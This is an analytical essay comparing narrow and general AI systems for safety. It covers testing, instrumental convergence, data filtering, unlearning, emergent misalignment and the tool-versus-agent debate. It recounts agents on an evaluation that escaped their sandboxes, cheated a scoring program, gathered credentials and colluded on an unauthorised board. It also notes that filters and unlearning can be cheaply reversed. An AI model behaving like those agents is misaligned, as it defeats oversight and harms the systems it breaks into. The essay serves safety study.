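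A narrow system's failure rate is easier to estimate because tests can more closely resemble real use. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees 3,000 runs without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that a system meets the standard Tegmark cites for jet engines, less than one failure in a million hours, would take about three million hours without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A developer can collect photographs like those the police will compare, but nobody can draw a fair sample of everything people might ask a general model to do. The assumption also fails for a narrow system when somebody deliberately looks for inputs that fool it.

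Relins and Birks conclude that public services should prefer a narrow tool whenever one can solve the problem and the data and expertise to build it exist. They expect that agencies will often find no such tool, and say an agency should then record its reasons before adopting a general one. They would also pause the operational use of general models in policing until researchers can evaluate them there. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it draws on earlier research without comparing narrow and general tools in use. A police force can count a tool's errors and still use a bad one, and Relins and Birks admit that narrow tools have a bad record in criminal justice, from facial recognition to predictions of who will reoffend.

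In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, of how safely AI agents behave, and checked whether each gives the agent rules that an observer could verify. An observer could verify a rule against cancelling a flight that has already departed, but not an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, because it leaves "unsafe" undefined. Only five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a specific job had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. These numbers are small, and researchers may have been able to write more verifiable rules than they did.

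Hong and colleagues then examined 126 requirements for customer-service agents, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74 per cent), nearly always with a simple check. For instance, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the booking software can check whether the flight has left and, if it has, block the cancellation whatever the model has decided. When the rules were only in the agents' instructions, agents broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. A language model wrote the medical rules, so a real hospital might want different ones.

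These agents ran on general language models with a limited job and a limited set of tools, so the result is good evidence for narrowing the job but weak evidence for narrowing the model. Relins and Birks would still count such an agent as general-purpose, since they classify a system by the model inside it. They are right to do so for some errors. A check in the booking software can stop a wrongful cancellation, but it cannot stop the agent from telling a passenger something false. Hong and colleagues list invented information among the problems that such checks cannot solve.

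A bounded task can also be hard to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the examples of moderating and recommending online content. A complete formal description of such a task might run to more than a million lines of code, and people disagree about the right result. When they do, the researchers suggest specifying who decides and by what procedure, as constitutions do for laws. So narrowness helps with testing mainly when the task has a clear test of success, and narrow models have also done best on those tasks.

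### Limiting the damage

El-Mhamdi and colleagues take another argument from software engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules, each with one defined job, and give each module only the access its job requires, a rule called least privilege. An AI model that only answers questions needs its input and some computing hardware, but not the internet, the user's files or the webcam. If an attacker takes over the model, or if it has a hidden flaw, the harm is limited to what the model can access. Tightly connected services lack this protection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think the foreign attackers who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 may have endangered all of its customers as well as the American institutions they were targeting.

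They also argue that large general models give attackers more ways in. Broad training data come partly from dubious websites, which makes examples planted by attackers harder to spot. Models that accept long inputs give attackers more room to override their safeguards. However, the research they cite is about model size and data variety, which are not quite the same as generality. They define a system as specialised if outsiders can ask it for only a few services. A recommendation system with trillions of parameters would fit that definition but still have many of the weaknesses they attribute to general models.

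Least privilege works only if the program or person that receives a model's output checks it. If a mail program automatically sends every reply a model drafts, an attacker could use the model to spread malicious messages. A recommendation system only produces a list of posts, but it can cause widespread harm if it promotes hate speech and people act on it.

Narrow systems can also learn the wrong goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program that learned to hit the same targets over and over for points instead of finishing the race. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a program that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always at the end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program went to the end of the level instead. Neither mistake mattered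 much, because each program could only play its game.

### What a system needs in order to resist control

A system with the wrong goal is far more dangerous if it can keep people from correcting it. Many researchers expect capable agents to try, because many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power, information and staying switched on would help an agent cure a disease, win a lawsuit or sell shoes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system managing a company's supply chain, which could run deliveries more efficiently if it controlled more of the suppliers and nobody interrupted it. The system might therefore seek control and try to avoid interruption without wanting power in any human sense.

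A toy example shows where the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is the best choice for nine goals in ten. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites formal work by Turner and colleagues that finds a similar tendency across a wide range of goals. But developers do not pick goals at random, and successfully training an agent to stop when asked would change the odds.

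Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may predict little, because people often cannot rank an agent's options by power unless they know a good deal about its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, a chance a narrow system would not normally have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences, including the formal theorems, establishes a version of the claim strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

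Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is concerned with systems that combine advanced abilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards a goal. Strategic awareness means understanding, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power in the real world would achieve. A chess program plans towards a goal but lacks strategic awareness. Switching it off mid-game would prevent it from winning, but it can't do anything about this because it represents only the board and the pieces. It has no information about computers, operators or the fact that it is a program.

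Bengio and colleagues divide agency into the actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence, which includes its knowledge. They argue that the dangers of losing control require all three, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. They mainly propose a general AI without goals, but they also discuss narrow agents, which have goals but little knowledge outside their field. Developers could train a narrow agent on data for one task, or on examples from one field that a general model generates. They could also limit its actions, so that a driving system could only drive, and have a separate AI without goals check each proposed action for possible harm.

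Bengio and colleagues expect that a specialised agent, even one that outperformed every person in its field, could not escape human control by itself as long as the field did not give it expertise in hacking, persuasion or anything else that would help it escape. Carlsmith thinks that specialised systems might be easier to align and that their failures would matter less. He adds that the available techniques may push developers towards generality anyway.

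Neither work tested these claims on a real system. The reasoning is still sound for a system whose knowledge stays narrow, since a system cannot deliberately carry out a plan that depends on facts it cannot represent. It is weaker for an agent that keeps learning as it works, because its knowledge may broaden. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a narrow agent might create more capable versions of itself.

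### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, general agents acted outside their assigned task on a large scale. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board.

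OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation problem (Fortune, 2026). Greenblatt explains that they found a way to cheat on all the exercises within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The later effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they were trying to satisfy. Some agents stopped working on their own exercise and instead gathered access, credentials and information that might help the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, and here the final goal was only to pass a test. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but the group went ahead.

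Poor containment explains much of what happened. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet use in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security failure in July didn't know the board existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June and that OpenAI let the run continue.

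After the incident, OpenAI found that its unreleased models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, so the test conditions mattered a great deal. But a hundredfold fall can still leave a lot of misbehaviour. If agents misbehaved in one run in a thousand during testing, they would still do so in ten of every million normal runs. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

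The agents kept going because they were autonomous. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things the longer they reasoned. A chatbot without tools could only have given a wrong answer or suggested an attack for someone else to carry out.

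It is harder to say how much generality contributed. The earliest signs of the behaviour came in May, during everyday tasks rather than the hacking exercises. One agent, given a spreadsheet task that referred to files it could not reach, tried to get them through an internal service. Another lacked a file of protein data and left a note asking other agents for it. Without that file, AlphaFold would fail, because it has no information about other agents and no way to write to them. In July, agents read the research paper about ExploitGym to work out how the scoring program would grade them, which takes broad knowledge of language and computers. However, an agent trained only for hacking might also have broken out of the same sandboxes.

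OpenAI's findings do not separate these causes, which would require repeating the test with one cause removed at a time. The outside evidence is also limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

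Better containment would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have removed their tendency to cheat. The incident is also evidence against relying on narrow assignments for control. Each agent was assigned a single exercise on an isolated computer, but the model behind it could do much more than the exercise required. Relins and Birks's advice to judge a system by its model rather than its packaging applies here.

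### Harm from narrow systems

Some narrow systems are dangerous because of the knowledge they contain. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion article, argues that a malicious expert could develop a biological weapon without AGI, using only a model with powerful biological abilities. The expert would supply the purpose and the planning, so the model would be dangerous even without goals of its own or any training on computers. Aguirre raises this kind of concern about expert systems for virology.

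Transformer makes the same point about large-scale cyberattacks. Hacking differs from biology, though, because a hacking agent can act directly on other computers, including the one it runs on, whereas a person has to act on a protein model's results. A narrow hacking agent could therefore help criminals and also be unusually hard to contain. This is why Bengio and colleagues want to keep hacking expertise out of narrow agents that they otherwise consider fairly safe.

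Narrow automation caused accidents before language models existed. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent out a flood of unintended orders, losing the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries, which automatically classify the objects their radar detects, mistakenly shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. Neither system used the learning methods behind today's AI, but both had a bounded task and few possible outputs; the trading program, for example, could only place orders. A small range of outputs limits the damage only if each output is fairly harmless and people have time to step in.

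Narrow systems can also cause harm when they interact. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales and helped drive American share prices sharply down. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. A developer who tested each program alone could easily have missed the problem. Testing a narrow system by itself is therefore not enough if many others will respond to what it does.

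Those programs did not aim to cooperate, but Bengio and colleagues worry about agents that would collude deliberately, because each could then achieve more of its own goal at people's expense. Nobody would have to program them to do this, and narrow agents with complementary skills might together do what none could do alone. Bengio and colleagues base this argument on game theory and report no experiment with narrow agents.

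The Hugging Face agents divided up work and shared discoveries across separate sandboxes, which makes collusion among general agents more plausible. But those agents shared a language and could understand each other's notes. A driving system and a drug-discovery robot would have no obvious way to recognise each other as partners. They would be more likely to do so if developers connected them through a general model, which is one way that separate tools could become an agent.

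### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

The evidence on accidents favours narrow systems wherever people can define a correct result. A hospital that knows how often its scan-reading software misses a tumour can decide which scans a doctor should read again. It can't have a similar error rate for a general model that answers whatever staff ask. The narrow system has this advantage only if the hospital measures errors on its own patients. Companies that use general agents can get part of the same protection by adding code that blocks forbidden actions, so they don't always have to give up generality to prevent the worst mistakes.

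The risk that a narrow model will be misused depends mainly on its field. A weather model is of little use to a terrorist, while a powerful model of viruses might help an expert more than a chatbot would. One advantage of separate narrow models is that a government could restrict access to the virus model and leave the weather model open. The developer of a general model has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, or try to remove particular abilities from the model. However, narrow models can be cheap to train, as AlphaFold was compared with GPT-4, so more people could build or copy a dangerous one.

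The strongest argument for narrow systems is about loss of control, but it is also the one researchers have tested least. Even Transformer, which warns that narrow AI could cause disasters, accepts that loss of control depends on AGI. The Hugging Face incident suggests that it can happen with less capable systems. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days, even though more than a fifth of the exercises in the test were still too hard for any of its models. It was enough that the agents could hack, kept trying and cooperated with one another. A laboratory that wants the safety of a narrow system would have to keep such abilities out of the model, because giving a general model a narrow job did not contain it.

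## Can a capable model be made narrow?

A model can be narrow in ability or in permission. A model with narrow ability lacks the knowledge and skills for work outside its field, while one with narrow permission may have them, but its operator limits the tools it can access and the actions it can take. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had broad ability and narrow permission.

Developers can try to narrow a model's ability by training it from scratch on data from one domain, filtering unwanted subjects out of broad training data, or cutting down an existing general model. They can also leave its ability alone and restrict only what it is allowed to do. A company that wants a model to write programs in Python could take any of these four approaches, but the resulting products would be rather different.

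### Training on one domain

The simplest way to keep other subjects out of a model is never to train on them. AlphaFold, for example, contains no hidden knowledge of hacking that someone could recover. Anyone who wanted a general model would have to train one from scratch.

But some skills are very hard to learn from narrow data. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed this with small networks and an artificial puzzle. Each input was a string of 64 zeros and ones, plus four switches. Each switch referred to its own four positions in the string, and the network had to learn which ones. When one switch was on, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in that switch's positions was odd or even. When all four were on, it had to do this for all sixteen positions together.

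Of forty networks trained on a mixture of the four small problems and the large one, 27 learned the large one, most of them within 200 million examples. Another forty networks were trained only on the large problem, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

The reason is that a network starting on the large problem gets almost no sign of whether it is getting closer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, and a network that has found fifteen of the right ones still predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Each small problem involves only four positions, which can be chosen in 635,376 ways. Once a network has learned the small problems, it can solve the large one by combining four answers. Michaud and colleagues think the networks did this in successive layers. In support of this, networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room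 to build one step on another, learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but not that it often is. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and point out that driverless cars don't need to be trained on a library of text. Their caution is notable because one of them, Tegmark, prefers AI tools to AGI and so would have reason to hope that narrow training works.

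If the company with the coding model trained it only on Python files, the model would learn to continue Python files. But customers write in English, and they ask for features like half-price tickets for members on public holidays. The comments in program files would teach the model some English and a little about holidays, but from few examples. The model could also still write harmful programs, since these are programs too.

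### Filtering the training data

A developer who needs a broad model without knowledge of one dangerous subject can remove texts on that subject before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons, then trained several language models from scratch on the rest, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list. A small language model could then check whether the flagged content was really a concern. This filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

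The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the removed subject. On that subject, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately instead of choosing from a list.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on texts about it. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

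This is impressive by the standards of the field, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that an attacker who already has suitable texts could reverse the filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be the harder part. The research collection they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. The filter is therefore a weak barrier to a well-equipped laboratory, though it may be a serious one to an amateur.

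A filter also fails if somebody supplies the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about the removed subject. An agent with a search engine might find such passages on its own.

Dropping whole documents is imprecise, because an article on farming may contain two sentences about disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they dropped whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered model scored about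 as well as chance. It was slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to filtering. They removed medical documents, and once every 50 training steps they also trained the model to predict some of those documents badly. Their model, which had about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens the model processed in pretraining. Both token counts are far smaller than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments are hard to compare. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models on difficult questions.

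Developers can also filter a narrow model's training data to weaken it in a chosen area. Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, on data that left out the proteins of viruses. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, while performance on viral proteins fell, most of all in the largest models. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The largest model still predicted the effects of mutations in the influenza family almost as well as one trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most, so even a narrow model can regain a dangerous speciality cheaply if the data are available.

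The company could filter the data for its coding model in the same way. Removing virology would hardly affect programmers, but removing knowledge of cyberattacks would, because they have to recognise a security flaw to fix it. In either case, the model would still be general, though missing some knowledge, because the filter leaves its other abilities, such as planning and persuasion. To make the model narrow, the company would have to filter out nearly every subject but one, which amounts to training on one domain.

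O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it than unfiltered ones. If tendencies are harder to filter than facts, a developer could not rely on filtering to remove the persistence and cheating that the Hugging Face agents showed.

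### Cutting down a general model

Filtering comes before pretraining, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. Developers can narrow an existing model in three ways:

- Pruning deletes parts of a network, such as the neurons that contribute least to the wanted task.
- Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first.
- Unlearning is further training that makes a model perform badly on a chosen subject while preserving the rest.

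In the puzzle networks that Michaud and colleagues studied, two unrelated skills often shared neurons. Sharing makes pruning harder, because the neurons a developer keeps for one skill, such as writing Python, may also support others. Even after the researchers pruned a network as much as they could while keeping one skill, a little training could often bring back part of the other. But when they first retrained the network with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons, they could prune away the unwanted skill and could not recover it.

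Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's small general language model, for Python. After some retraining on Python files, the pruned models predicted Python code as well as models of similar size trained from scratch on much more data. This was true whether the models trained from scratch had learned from Python files alone or by distillation from a larger model. Pruning may therefore be the cheapest way for the coding company to get a small Python model. However, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them, which suggests that the skill is spread across the network. The researchers also did not test what else the pruned models could do, so these may be small general models rather than narrow ones.

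Unlearning can likewise leave a skill in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English only. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one recovered the language much faster. They also trained a new network from scratch to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether an ability is absent or suppressed.

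Lee and colleagues concluded that developers should first apply unlearning and then distil the result into a new network. They also tried a cheaper variant, which damages the old network instead of replacing it:

new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + αβ × random noise

α sets how much of the old network is destroyed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model. Raising α made the removed skill harder to restore but took more computing. At the method's strongest, the skill was as hard to restore as in a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power and required people to label only 0.01 per cent of the data. These results came from small models on artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters,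 the method slowed the return of weapons-related knowledge, but the model scored nearly 5 per cent lower on a test of general knowledge, and the advantage over rival methods was less clear.

Many larger models contain "experts", small sub-networks from which a router picks a few for each token. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, added eight new experts to every layer that had them. Text on a hazardous subject could change only the new experts, while ordinary text trained the old experts without using the new ones. The researchers then deleted the new experts and used a little conventional unlearning to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained. One of their models was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Chen and colleagues had adapted to materials science. The scores below are percentages on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give 25.

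| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology | The same, after further training | General knowledge, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| Conventional unlearning (the most effective method at first) | 44.1 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Removable experts | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.7 |

The further training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life sciences left out. It nearly reversed the conventional unlearning, though it wasn't intended to. The removable experts did much better, but the test favoured this method because Jin and colleagues kept the new experts attached during the further training and deleted them only afterwards. Someone who downloads the finished model would train it without those experts, so these figures do not show how well the removal would survive a deliberate attack. The clean-up also accounted for much of the drop in score.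 In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3, and the clean-up lowered it to 29.6.

The method lets a developer make two products from one model, a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for the public. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related technique that steers unwanted knowledge into removable parts of the model during pretraining. For the same amount of removal, the technique preserved wanted abilities better than filtering the training data, but it required some extra computation.

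If the coding company used this procedure to reduce its model's knowledge of hacking, it would have to check for itself whether the model could still program. Qwen3.5's score fell from 57.6 to 28.2 on a test of knowledge relevant to cyberattacks and by less than two points on general knowledge, but none of the general tests required it to write a program. The same procedure cut another model's score in school mathematics from 71.4 to 53.6, although further training recovered most of the loss.

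### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Michaud and colleagues note that most developers of specialised language models simply fine-tune a general one. This adds skill in their field but usually removes little of the model's other ability. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

Narrow fine-tuning can even change how a model behaves in areas unrelated to the training. If the model becomes broadly misaligned as a result, researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, a general model trained to write programs with hidden security flaws might also give harmful advice about health or money.

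Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since some questions bring out much worse answers than others. They compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that the training had shifted it in similar directions for the training prompts and for separate questions used to test alignment. They also varied the learning schedule in search of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example.

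AlphaFold could not go wrong in this way. Bad training would make it predict the wrong protein shapes, but it does nothing else that the training could affect. A general model keeps its other abilities after narrow fine-tuning, and the training may affect how it uses them. If the coding company fine-tunes a general model on its own programs, it will still have a general model with a speciality. It should test the model's behaviour well beyond programming, including on subjects its customers are never supposed to raise.

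### Limiting what a general model may do

The fourth route leaves the model unchanged and uses the software around it to limit what it can do. In an example from Hong and colleagues, booking software blocks an airline's AI agent from making forbidden cancellations. The airline mainly pays for ordinary software checks, which cost far less than training a model.

Better models break fewer rules but still break some, so the software checks remain worth having. On one customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52 to 20 per cent. Hong and colleagues think the checks may even help an agent finish its task, because a refusal prompts it to try something else immediately.

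Permissions are easy to change. An operator can give an agent a tool or withdraw it without retraining the model. But anyone else who controls a copy of the model can change its permissions too, so if a developer publishes the parameters, users can run the model without the checks. If the developer keeps the parameters private, outsiders can still try to trick the model into helping them, and Rathi and Radford note that simple tricks defeat even the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents themselves got past their limits.

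Outsiders cannot fine-tune a model without its parameters, unless the developer sells that service. The ease of reversing a filter therefore matters most for models that anyone can download or that thieves might steal. A developer that keeps its model private can combine the routes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could filter out dangerous knowledge and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. The developer could then withdraw a user's access to that knowledge without changing the model.

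It is hard to limit a coding model to narrow permissions, because a program can do almost anything a computer can. The company could let its model work only on a copy of one project, with no passwords or network connection, and have a person approve each change. This would prevent a good deal of damage, but it would also stop the model from downloading a missing component or checking that the program works with an outside payment service. Customers would therefore press the company to relax the limits.

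### Tasks that resist narrowing

Medical imaging is much easier to narrow than programming. A model that looks for breast cancer takes a scan and returns a probability. A hospital can train it on past scans with known outcomes, and the model needs no language. However, the hospital may also want a system that reads the patient's history, takes her other illnesses into account and explains the result to her. That system is close to a general model, because it needs language, general medical knowledge and some understanding of what frightened people want to know.

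A rough test of whether a job suits a narrow model is whether someone could list in advance the kinds of input the job will bring and the kinds of answer it calls for. People can do this for protein structures, weather maps and bank payments, but not for translation, teaching, legal advice or most office work, because the customer may bring any subject. Translating a contract for hospital equipment, for example, requires knowledge of law, medicine and engineering in two languages. Programming for the public also belongs in this group, but a tool that only completes lines of Python does not.

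Other jobs are hard to narrow a model for because they need the knowledge that a developer would like to remove. Jin and colleagues found that removing hazardous biology mostly lowered scores in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the general knowledge test but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in scores. A model for vaccine research needs virology, so a laboratory that wants one has to control who may use it and for what.

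Nobody yet knows how far developers could, in principle, narrow a general model. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model's intelligence may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should be able to move the few that a job requires into a small model. Or it may come mainly from a single method of reasoning that the model applies to everything, and then removing its generality might also remove what made it good at the job.

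## Would AI tools turn into agents?

A lab that cannot make a capable model narrow could still limit it to answering questions, on any subject, and leave people to decide what to do with the answers. Researchers have argued since 2012 about whether such a tool would become an agent, and events since 2023 have tested some of their predictions.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky proposed the idea while reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the institute. The institute expected AGI to pursue a goal, so it was looking for a safe one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) thought any such agent would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people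 had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody could test the theory before the world's safety depended on it.

Karnofsky preferred the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it or ask for another. He said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so he expected that they could do the same with AGI. He also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about a result.

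One objection was that a system has to collect data to give good answers, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could work with the data it had and, if more would help, tell people what to collect and why.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered that Karnofsky had not said how the tool would understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan and explain it. Even explaining a plan is not simple. A chess program's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves, and a biologist could not confirm a cure for cancer by reading the DNA sequence that a tool proposed. The programmers might therefore train the tool to give explanations that people understand and accept, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader, which is close to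 what Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the normal form of software, since people mostly notice the programs that consult them. Cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

The short post *Tools want to become agents* raises a further problem. If a user asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources the user controls, the best plan may be to let the tool do the work, since it is one of those resources. A tool with no wish for power could still recommend this because it was the correct answer.

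### Why agents might outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argues that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If a machine takes *a* minutes and a person takes *h* minutes, and the machine becomes *s* times faster, then

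overall speed-up = (*a* + *h*) / (*a*/*s* + *h*)

Suppose an AI takes 45 minutes to write a program and a person takes 15 minutes to check it. With an AI ten times faster, the writing takes 4.5 minutes and the whole job takes 19.5, about three times faster than before. However fast the AI gets, the check keeps the job from becoming more than four times faster. Without the check, it would already be about thirteen times faster. The check took a quarter of the total time at first and now takes more than three quarters. As the AI gets faster, dropping the check would save a larger share of the time.

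People may also contribute less as the AI improves. In chess contests that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Gwern adds that people who usually follow a computer's advice lose the skill they would need to check it. These problems do not make it safe to remove people. Gwern is not surprised by Knight Capital's losses, because high-speed trading firms cannot put many people between the program and the market.

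Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a program might have to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it tested random temperatures, it would need about a thousand experiments to get within a degree. If it could choose each temperature, it would start at 500, see whether the material had melted, and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten experiments. In harder tasks, useful examples may never turn up by chance. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a program that only studies recordings of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became better than any human by playing against itself.

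This argument defines "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine or which examples to train on. Such choices don't let a program buy things or stop people from switching it off. A developer could also use them during training and then sell a product that only answers questions. The learning argument therefore gives laboratories a reason to let systems experiment, but it doesn't show that the finished system must act freely in the world. The economic argument is harder to answer because customers often want the job done, just as someone who asks for directions, in Gwern's example, wants to arrive.

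### General ability from many services

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought both sides were too attached to the idea of a single machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task and stops. Some translate texts or design aircraft parts, and others develop and test new services. Someone who needed a new ability would ask for a service that provided it. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, without any one of them needing a goal of its own.

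Many of Drexler's services would have broad knowledge but do a narrow task. A translation system, for example, would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, but it only takes a text in one language, returns it in another and then stops.

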